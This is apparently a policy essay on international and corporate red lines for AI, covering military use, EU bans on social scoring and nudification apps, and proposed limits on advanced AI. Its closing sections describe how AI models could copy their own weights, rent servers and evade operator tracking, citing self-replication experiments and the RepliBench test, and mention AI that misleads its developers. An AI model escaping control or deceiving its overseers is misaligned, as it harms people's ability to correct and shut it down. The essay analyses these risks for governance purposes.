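On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list from its AI principles. In a blog post that day, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but no longer names any use it will refuse.

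Google's reasons deserve some weight, since a democratic country may need good AI to defend itself, and a company that helps to shoot down missiles is not obviously doing wrong. But they support narrowing the ban, for instance to allow defensive systems, rather than removing the whole list as Google did. Google needed no outside agreement to make the change, and a customer or employee who had relied on the old pledge had no obvious way to enforce it.

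### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's limits were stronger than Google's because they were part of its supply terms with a customer. When the US defence department awarded Anthropic its $200 million agreement in July 2025, those terms excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic would not drop its two exclusions, and Hegseth gave it until 27 February to agree.

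Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also wrote that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

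Therefore, only the exclusion of mass domestic surveillance is a red line in the strict sense. The weapons exclusion is closer to a risk threshold, because better models could remove the objection. Neither exclusion protected people in other countries from surveillance, and Amodei explicitly supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

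The department's argument about authority was reasonable. Voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and a commander needs to know that a system won't become unavailable during an operation because the supplier reads the contract differently. Its claim that lawful use already excluded what Anthropic feared is less convincing. Buying commercial data in bulk can be legal, and the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each target, so "any lawful use" could cover much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out.

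Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

The part of the agreement that OpenAI published allows the department to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said the agreement fixes these rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change of policy would not loosen them. However, the policy in force at the time already permitted some weapons to select and attack targets on their own.

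Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law, giving more weight to the military's choice of suppliers during a war than to the company's financial losses. While the litigation continued, Anthropic could work for other federal agencies but remained excluded from defence contracts.

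### What consent can and cannot secure

Google gave up its limit, while Anthropic kept its limits but lost its customer. Neither company could keep the American armed forces from using AI in a particular way. A company's refusal matters most when no rival can supply a comparable model, but in February 2026 OpenAI was ready to sign.

Government declarations also depend on consent. The 167 votes for the 2025 resolution on military AI show wide agreement that the subject needs attention, but they cannot make up for the loss of the American vote if the purpose is to restrain American forces. The United States changed sides without having to give notice or persuade Congress.

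Limits that depend on consent are still useful. Governments have written down principles that a later administration could endorse again without starting from nothing, and Anthropic's refusal forced the Pentagon to state publicly that it did not want to conduct mass domestic surveillance or use weapons without human involvement. Congress could turn that statement into law by forbidding both uses, whichever company supplies the model, and by the Pentagon's own account this would not prevent it from doing anything it wants to do.

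## Banned civilian uses: social scoring, mass surveillance and sexual deepfakes

Red lines on civilian uses of AI have gone further into law than those on weapons. Nearly every government has endorsed a sentence opposing social scoring and mass surveillance. The European Union has made ten practices illegal, including some kinds of scoring and surveillance.

### UNESCO's sentence on scoring and surveillance

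In November 2021 the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It says that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reports that Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the text, called these technologies invasive but named no country or company that used them.

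The UNESCO sentence has no exceptions, so on paper it is stricter than anything in EU law. But it doesn't define its terms, so a government with a camera on every street corner can say that it is fighting crime, not conducting mass surveillance. China and Russia were members of UNESCO when it adopted the text. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that states could apply it on a "voluntary" basis, and that UNESCO's members included known users of AI surveillance.

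UNESCO's constitution does require members to bring a recommendation to the attention of their authorities and to report on what they have done about it, in this case every four years. Governments write these reports themselves, and UNESCO cannot carry out inspections. UNESCO also helps countries assess how ready their laws and institutions are for AI. These assessments may reveal that a country has no data protection law, but they are not designed to find secret surveillance programmes.

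The United States had left UNESCO in 2018 and so took no part in adopting the text. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. Leaving changes little in law, because the sentence never bound any member. The United States will no longer have to report, and UNESCO will lose about 8% of its budget. The withdrawal could affect UNESCO's work with poorer countries more than American policy.

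### What the EU has made illegal

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act originally contained eight bans, listed in Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025). A 2026 amendment added two more.

| Practice | What is illegal | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Ordinary persuasion, and tricks that do little harm |
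| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability or poverty, with significant harm likely | The same conduct where significant harm is unlikely |
| Social scoring | Rating people over time on their behaviour or traits, if the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | Scores with a relevant purpose and proportionate effects, such as most credit scores |
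| Predicting crime | Estimating someone's risk of offending solely from a profile or personality traits | Helping a person assess verifiable facts about a crime; forecasts about places |
| Face databases | Gathering facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras for facial recognition | Collecting images of a particular person |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring the emotions of workers, pupils or students from biometric data | Medical and safety uses; reading customers' emotions |
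| Biometric categorisation | Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling lawfully acquired images, and some police uses |
| Live facial recognition | Police use in public places | Three purposes, with prior approval |
| Sexual deepfakes | Making realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent | Material made with explicit consent; cartoons; medical uses |
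| Child sexual abuse material | Making it with AI | Lawful police investigations and safety testing |

For most of these practices, the Act forbids companies to sell the system and organisations to use it. It does not ban AI that copies itself, and it deals with impersonation by requiring chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI.

Several of the bans are weaker than their names suggest. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*, a social score is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate". A welfare office could therefore defend its score as a proportionate response to fraud, which an absolute red line would not allow.

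The word "solely" similarly limits the ban on predicting crime. A police force may argue that one further fact, such as an earlier arrest, takes its software outside the ban. The exception for biometric categorisation is even vaguer. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the ban doesn't cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", and it is unclear how much police work that phrase exempts.

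Global Partners Digital sees broad agreement on red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate or exploit people. The EU has legislated on all four, but each ban covers only part of what campaigners mean by the term. The EU's narrower wording has an advantage over UNESCO's sentence because a judge can apply it to a particular system.

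The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, published non-binding guidelines on them. Fines became possible that August. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities started wider enforcement of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

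A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000. This may matter a great deal for nudification apps, since many of their makers are probably small.

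### When police may scan a crowd

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted or missing people as they walk past a camera. SAIG sets out the three purposes for which EU police may still use it:

- to search for victims of serious crimes or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and serious threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in crimes punishable by at least four years in prison.

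Police may search only for specific people, and only if their country has passed a law allowing it. A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the results.

These are serious safeguards, but a city has to install the cameras and software before it can search for a kidnapped child. Once the equipment is in place, only the rules prevent police from using it more widely, which is what worries supporters of a complete ban. Their opponents ask what a police chief should tell the child's parents if the cameras are there but the software is switched off. Governments refused a complete ban when they negotiated the Act because that question is hard to answer.

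Article 5 does not ban police from running recorded footage through the same software afterwards. The Act treats this as a high-risk use, which is legal but subject to duties such as testing and human oversight. The 2026 amendment delays these duties until 2 December 2027 for biometrics and law enforcement, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

### Foreign companies, armies and private users

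The AI Act covers any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies if people use their systems' output in the EU, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For example, a firm in Texas that analyses video of office workers in Berlin and sends their employer a report on their moods would break the ban on emotion recognition at work, even if the software never leaves Texas. Free, open-source systems are exempt from much of the Act, but not from the bans in Article 5.

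The largest gap is the Act's exemption for systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, which applies even when a private contractor runs them. An intelligence agency could therefore score citizens or scan crowds without breaching Article 5. It could also conduct the kind of mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to support for the Pentagon. Other law, including the European Convention on Human Rights, still limits what agencies may do. The exemption also does not cover a camera network that police share for ordinary crime, because the network is not used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

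The Act also leaves a gap for exports. It protects the European market, so a European company may build an emotion-recognition system for schools if it sells it only outside Europe. EU export rules require licences for some surveillance technology, but they do not repeat Article 5's list of banned practices. If the EU regarded these practices as unacceptable everywhere, it would presumably stop its companies from selling the tools abroad.

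### How sexual deepfakes joined the list

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act and delaying parts of it, but the proposal contained no new ban on sexual deepfakes. A few weeks later, people began using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photos of women into sexualised images, which they posted on the social network X.

European authorities opened investigations into X under existing online platform and data protection laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. Those laws covered the spread of the images and the use of personal data, but did not directly ban selling the tool. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led work on the amendment, told Euronews (2026) that people saw "a lacuna in the law" and viewed the simplification package as a chance to fill it.

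The European Parliament and member governments agreed to ban AI nudification tools in May 2026, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) called global outrage over Grok. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), and the ban began to apply on 2 December. The process took just over a year from the first proposal, while the parties to the Geneva weapons convention have spent thirteen years without agreeing to negotiate.

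Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company that sells an app for digitally undressing people without their consent breaks the law whatever filters it adds. A company that sells a general image generator breaks the law only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, and the company lacks adequate safeguards against this.

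The ban is therefore a red line in the strict sense for undressing apps, but closer to a risk threshold for general image generators. This compromise is sensible because a stricter rule could have outlawed most image generators.

The rule for image generators is also one of the few red lines on AI behaviour in binding law, as it requires developers to build systems that refuse certain requests. Nobody can prove that a model will never misbehave, so the rule instead requires developers to match the state of the art, for example by cleaning training data and filtering output, and to correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

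The ban covers only realistic material that shows intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. Many of the Grok images that caused the outrage put real women in bikinis, and the amendment doesn't cover such images if they expose no intimate parts. The women shown may have other legal remedies, but not under Article 5.

Article 5 also does not cover most people who use these apps at home, because the Act's duties for users do not apply to private individuals acting for purely personal reasons. A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate is therefore a matter for criminal law. A separate EU directive from 2024 gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create such images and share them publicly.

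### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU with 46 member states, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

The convention requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it does not list any forbidden uses. A government could therefore consider social scoring, decide to allow it and still comply, although other parties could ask for its reasons.

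The main difficulty in the negotiations was how to treat private companies. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". According to the treaty register in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway promised to apply the principles to private companies, the EU said it would do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

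Parties also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

By October 2026, 21 parties had signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence: the EU, 15 members of the Council of Europe (including Britain, Norway and Ukraine), Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States. China and Russia had not signed. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

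The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027. The United States seems unlikely to ratify under an administration that opposes international AI rules, but the convention can take effect without it.

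### Enforcement so far

When the Commission announced the new ban on 2 December 2026, it gave the maximum fines but cited no penalty under the older bans. The lack of examples is hard to interpret, because large companies had little reason to sell social scoring systems in Europe anyway, and many governments were late in naming the authorities that should look for offenders. Meta and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland, but the Irish AI Office was only five months old when the deepfake ban began to apply, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

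The same article gives the first evidence on compliance with the new ban. On the afternoon of 2 December, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. Together the ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The figures come from research by Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, for Green members of the European Parliament.

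The sites had more than four months' notice of the ban, but only the one clearly within a European court's reach appears to have acted. A check on the first day cannot show how well the ban will work in a year, and the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

An older case shows how hard it can be to collect fines from a company outside the EU. Clearview AI, based in New York, built a facial recognition database from billions of photos it took from the internet, which Article 5 now forbids. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview told the Dutch authority that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. European regulators claimed authority over the company, but it had no European office or bank account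 from which they could collect the money.

Regulators may do better by targeting the companies that nudification sites depend on. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that Meta had shown more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools that year, and that five of the ten leading sites used services from Cloudflare, which helps websites run. These companies have far more to lose in Europe than an anonymous site does. The European Commission seems to agree, as its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that it asked Google, Apple and Meta on the ban's first day what they were doing to keep the apps off their services.

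Removing an app will not remove the model behind it, and The Next Web concludes that the capability stays online for the next app. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, audited small AI applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that only 3% moderated their own output. The amendment could reach some of these developers, since open-source systems get no exemption from Article 5. But once people have downloaded a model, nobody can add safeguards to their copies.

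### Uses that cross the lines

Hungary has come closest to openly defying the ban on live facial recognition. In March 2025 its parliament allowed police to ban Pride marches and to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned march was a petty offence, far below the four-year threshold, so scanning the crowd live would breach Article 5. If police compared photographs with their database later, the ban would not apply. The Act counts identification after "limited short delays" as live, to prevent police from evading the ban by waiting briefly, but does not say how long a short delay can be.

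Europe's clearest case of harmful scoring predates the Act. The Dutch tax authority used risk-scoring software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The authority wrongly accused thousands of families and ordered many to repay large sums, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Article 5 would probably forbid such a system today, because nationality has no legitimate bearing on whether someone claims benefits honestly.

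China's social credit system, the usual example of social scoring, consists largely of government blacklists, for instance of people who ignore court judgments. Being blacklisted can stop people from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. Some cities have tried giving citizens points, but there is no single national score, and much of the system involves little AI.

China's surveillance in Xinjiang is much harder to reconcile with the UNESCO sentence. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police there used a platform that combined data on people's movements, phones and electricity use, and flagged people for investigation. China endorsed the sentence against mass surveillance two years later.

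Older human rights law has sometimes worked where no AI ban applied. Moscow police arrested Nikolay Glukhin in the metro in 2019, days after he staged a peaceful solo protest. He argued that they had found him by facial recognition. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had by then left the Council of Europe, so the ruling was unlikely to change Russian practice.

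Democracies outside the EU also use methods that Article 5 restricts. London's police regularly scan shoppers and commuters with live facial recognition to find people on a watchlist. British law allows this, although Britain has endorsed UNESCO's Recommendation and signed the Council of Europe's convention. The police say they delete the faces of people who don't match and that the cameras help them catch dangerous offenders. Whether this is mass surveillance depends on whether the term covers everyone a camera scans or only the people whose data the police keep. UNESCO's members never settled that question.

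### Regional law or international red line?

Article 5 is arguably not an international red line, because 27 neighbouring countries adopted it among themselves and the governments with the largest surveillance systems never accepted it. Defenders of the EU reply that its market is large enough that companies will build a single product for all countries that follows EU rules, and that other legislatures will copy its laws.

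The Grok case is some evidence for both sides. In January 2026, X said it had stopped Grok's account on the network from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. But it blocked the generation of similar images only in countries where they were illegal. A company that can tell where its users are can obey a regional ban without changing what it does elsewhere.

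Other governments' record of copying the European bans is also mixed. Britain is legislating against nudification tools, according to Digital Watch. Texas has banned social scoring by its government agencies since January 2026. Kazakhstan's AI law, signed in November 2025, also forbids social scoring, and in December 2024 Brazil's Senate approved a bill with a list of bans. South Korea adopted a broad AI law based partly on the same idea of graded risk, but left out the bans.

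The defenders are partly right about consumer products, because companies want access to the European market and voters in many countries dislike the same things. Their argument applies poorly to government surveillance, because an interior ministry outside Europe does not need that access, and its suppliers may not either. Most countries therefore seem much more likely to adopt and enforce a ban on sexual deepfakes than one on mass surveillance.

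### How the civilian lines do on the five tests

The EU's text is the most precise of any red line so far, though some of its detail sets out exceptions. UNESCO's sentence is too vague for an outsider to tell whether it has been breached. The Council of Europe's convention leaves each party to write its own bans.

Nearly all governments have accepted UNESCO's sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance, while the binding bans have only regional acceptance. Most governments readily condemn social scoring, and few admit to doing it. But many want the capability for mass surveillance, and some have already paid for it.

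The EU's bans have survived their first serious test. Companies and the US government pressed for lighter rules, and in 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's main duties by up to 16 months, but it added to the list of bans. Removing a ban would require the agreement of both Parliament and the member governments. They could use the same procedure to narrow a ban, for instance by adding an exception for police, which would attract less attention than repealing it.

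The nudification sites were ignoring the new ban on its first day, and AI surveillance continues in countries that endorsed the UNESCO sentence. No EU government has openly claimed a right to run a social scoring system, though welfare offices may be using scores that a court would find disproportionate.

Breaches of some of these bans are far easier to detect than breaches of the red lines on nuclear or autonomous weapons. Anyone can find a nudification site online, complain to a regulator or go to court, and the regulator can impose a fine. Police surveillance is harder to challenge, because people identified in a crowd by camera may never learn how the police found them.

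## Proposed red lines for advanced AI, and the UN dialogue and summits that could take them up

Since 2024, scientists have proposed international red lines against AI that copies itself without permission or helps someone make a biological weapon. The EU's list of bans covers neither, and by early December 2026 governments had not adopted either red line as an international prohibition.

### The Global Call and its deadline

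The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and back them with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

More than 200 people signed at the launch. By mid-2026 the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, listed over 300, including former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Signatories from AI developers include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, but no leading American developer did, and no government signed.

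The organisers offer examples of red lines but do not insist on any of them. Leaving the list open probably helped them attract supporters, since a former president and a laboratory's chief scientist can both call for red lines without agreeing on any particular one. But it also postponed the hardest argument, which is over what the red lines should be.

The organisers also suggested a timetable. Governments would endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026. A new UN scientific panel would explain which lines were clear enough to verify, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would publish a set of red lines in July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite treaty negotiations or a group of willing governments would start them. The first three steps did not happen.

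### From Beijing to Seoul

The idea predates the campaign. In 2018, experts and civil society organisations published the Universal Guidelines for AI, which included a duty to shut down any system that people could no longer control.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, unduly increase their own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own. The fifth red line forbids AI that can consistently mislead its developers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four, because developers could not rely on tests of such a system.

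Two months later, the safety organisation Concordia AI brought these lines to the AI summit in Seoul. It argued for continuous testing in every major centre of AI development, so that governments would know when any developer was approaching a red line.

At Seoul, 27 governments and the EU promised to identify the point at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Their statement gave two examples of severe risk: AI that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could escape human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. China attended but did not sign, although the Chinese company Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined companies' separate promise to set their own thresholds.

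The governments planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The declaration adopted there contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The companies did publish safety frameworks, so their voluntary promise produced more on this subject than the governments' did.

Some scientists have since asked for more, backing an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Because the ban could end, it is closer to a moratorium than a red line.

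### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The table compares the campaign's main examples for advanced and civilian AI with the nearest thing governments have accepted.

| Proposed line | Nearest government agreement |
|---|---|
| No copying or major self-improvement without human authorisation | The Seoul promise to identify a threshold; no shared threshold has followed |
| No help with weapons of mass destruction | The Seoul promise, for chemical and biological weapons; treaties ban those weapons but have no specific rules for AI models |
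| No uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack critical infrastructure | No international AI rule, though many countries punish the attacks themselves |
| No posing as a human | An EU rule that chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
| No superhuman persuasion of large populations | The EU ban on manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| No system that people cannot shut down | For civilian AI, only general calls for human oversight |
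| No AI-generated child sexual abuse material | The EU ban, and a G7 promise of coordinated measures |

The G7 leaders made that last promise at Évian, France, in June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The G7 had gone further in 2023, when it told organisations, through its Hiroshima process, not to develop or deploy AI in ways that undermine democratic values or facilitate terrorism. Compliance was voluntary, and the Évian texts did not mention the process.

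The General Assembly has adopted one broad limit by consensus. In March 2024, it called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. The resolution is not binding and does not name any such systems, so each government can decide that its own are acceptable. But because the United States proposed and wrote the resolution, it is harder to dismiss the idea of prohibited AI as a foreign imposition.

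### What a rule against self-replication would need

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* treats unauthorised self-replication as easier to define than most bad behaviour, so if any red line on AI behaviour can work, this one should. It would need a definition, a test, a threshold, an inspector and a consequence for violations.

The campaign's example would ban systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. The word "capable" is a problem because, read literally, it might extend the ban to most advanced coding agents. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are files, and any model that can operate a computer can copy a file.

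A narrower definition would cover only the act of a system copying its own weights to a computer its operator has not approved and starting to run there. That would exclude a cloud service that launches a hundred approved copies when demand rises. A harder case is an agent that rents a server and installs only its instructions and memory there, while still calling the original model over the internet. It has not moved any weights, but its operator may still have lost track of it. The drafters would also have to decide whether a developer could give "explicit" authorisation once, in advance, for everything its models do, because a line that allowed this would forbid very little.

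Researchers have already built tests of whether AI models can copy themselves. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, control of a computer that held their own weights and told them to replicate. Meta's model started a separate working copy of itself in 50% of its trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90%. Because the models were following instructions and nothing blocked them, these results do not show that a model would copy itself unasked, or that it could get out of a well-guarded data centre.

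RepliBench, a test that Britain's AI Security Institute published in 2025, is more informative because it breaks the task into parts, including obtaining money, computing power and the model's weights, and keeping a copy running. The best model at the time could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. Today's models are far more capable. The campaign cites a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which experts' median forecast for when AI could replicate and spread across the internet was 2027.

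A regulator would then have to set a threshold, such as forbidding the release of any model that completed the whole sequence unaided, even once in several hundred attempts, against the security an ordinary company uses. But a developer could release such a model after adding safeguards, so this would be a risk threshold. Only the ban on the act would be a red line in the strict sense. A workable rule would probably include both, because a ban on the act alone would take effect only after a copy had escaped.

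The campaign proposes an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with a role for the existing network of national AI safety institutes. Some of those institutes already test models before release. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 also lets developers voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing. The EU has stronger powers, since its AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists self-replication among the risks developers should consider.

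Checks just before release may come too late. Tanner and colleagues describe a July 2026 discussion among policy experts, at which one participant raised a recent breach of internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The breach happened while OpenAI researchers were testing the company's unreleased models. An inspector would therefore need to see how developers use their models internally, but participants complained that outsiders learn little about this beyond what companies choose to publish.

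The consequence would depend on what had gone wrong. A developer whose model failed the test could keep it off the market until security improved. If a model had actually copied itself, the developer would need to report it at once and help cloud companies find and shut down the copies. A fine could deter carelessness but could not stop a copy already running in another country.

### Four objections

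Critics say such lines are too vague to enforce. The article on the OECD's site answers that drafters can describe one case that is clearly allowed and one that is clearly forbidden, then use examples to narrow the grey area between them. This seems realistic for self-replication but is much less convincing for the campaign's line on persuasion that "demonstrably" exceeds that of human experts, because researchers have no agreed scale for persuasion and experts vary widely in their ability to persuade. Governments could start with the lines they can define, though this would leave some of the most worrying behaviour for later.

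Verification is a more serious difficulty, because developers cannot prove that a large language model will never misbehave. The article argues that regulators of nuclear power demand extremely low failure rates whether or not a company knows how to achieve them, and that AI developers who cannot meet the standard should likewise change their designs. But engineers can calculate how likely a reactor is to fail because they understand how its parts behave, and nobody can yet do the same for a language model. Enforcing this standard would stop the release of every leading model, which no government has been willing to do.

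The concentration of AI computing power in two countries would help with verification. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to figures Tanner and colleagues take from the UN's scientific panel. Inspectors watching the training of the largest models would have relatively few sites to visit, although both governments would have to let them in. Finding an escaped copy of a model would be much harder, because running a model takes far less equipment than training it.

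A third objection is that a country that accepts limits will fall behind rivals that ignore them. The campaign replies that red lines are the minimum that all governments can agree on, because even hostile governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. This reply is persuasive for unauthorised copying, because a company or an army gains nothing from a model it can no longer find or switch off.

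Developers deliberately use AI to build better AI, and a laboratory that had to stop for approval at each step of this self-improvement would fall behind one that did not. An agreement among developers might reduce the fear of falling behind. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and require adequate safeguards before a company passes each one.

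The last objection is that talk of runaway machines distracts from people whom AI is harming now. Red lines need not have this effect. Global Partners Digital, for example, wants them for surveillance, predictive policing and manipulation that are already happening. But the campaign's own workshops partly support the objection. The organisers report that the same six subjects came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The list does not include mass surveillance or social scoring.

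Human rights groups at the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026 asked for a different list of bans, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*: biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal AI, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They did not mention self-replication. The two groups use the same phrase and agree on manipulation, lethal weapons and weapons of mass destruction, but each leaves out something the other considers urgent. A government that wanted to avoid the subject could exploit this difference.

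### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the campaign's first chance to win over governments. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which was mainly about wider access to AI, skills and economic growth. The declaration's commitments were voluntary, and it set no red lines. Leading companies promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

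Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres took the opposite view, saying that governments could not leave the future of AI "to the whims of a few billionaires" (Digital Watch, *Keynote-António Guterres*). After the summit, Global Partners Digital warned that AI governance was drifting into a void.

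The summits suggest a trade-off between broad support and firm commitments. The United States and China both endorsed the declarations from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and from the New Delhi summit, but neither declaration limited what anyone may build. China did not join the Seoul statement, the only one in which governments promised to set thresholds.

### The UN's scientific panel

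The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss policy. The resolution limits both to non-military AI, so neither can formally take up autonomous weapons or nuclear command.

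The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, though the United States had let the panel's founding resolution pass without a vote.

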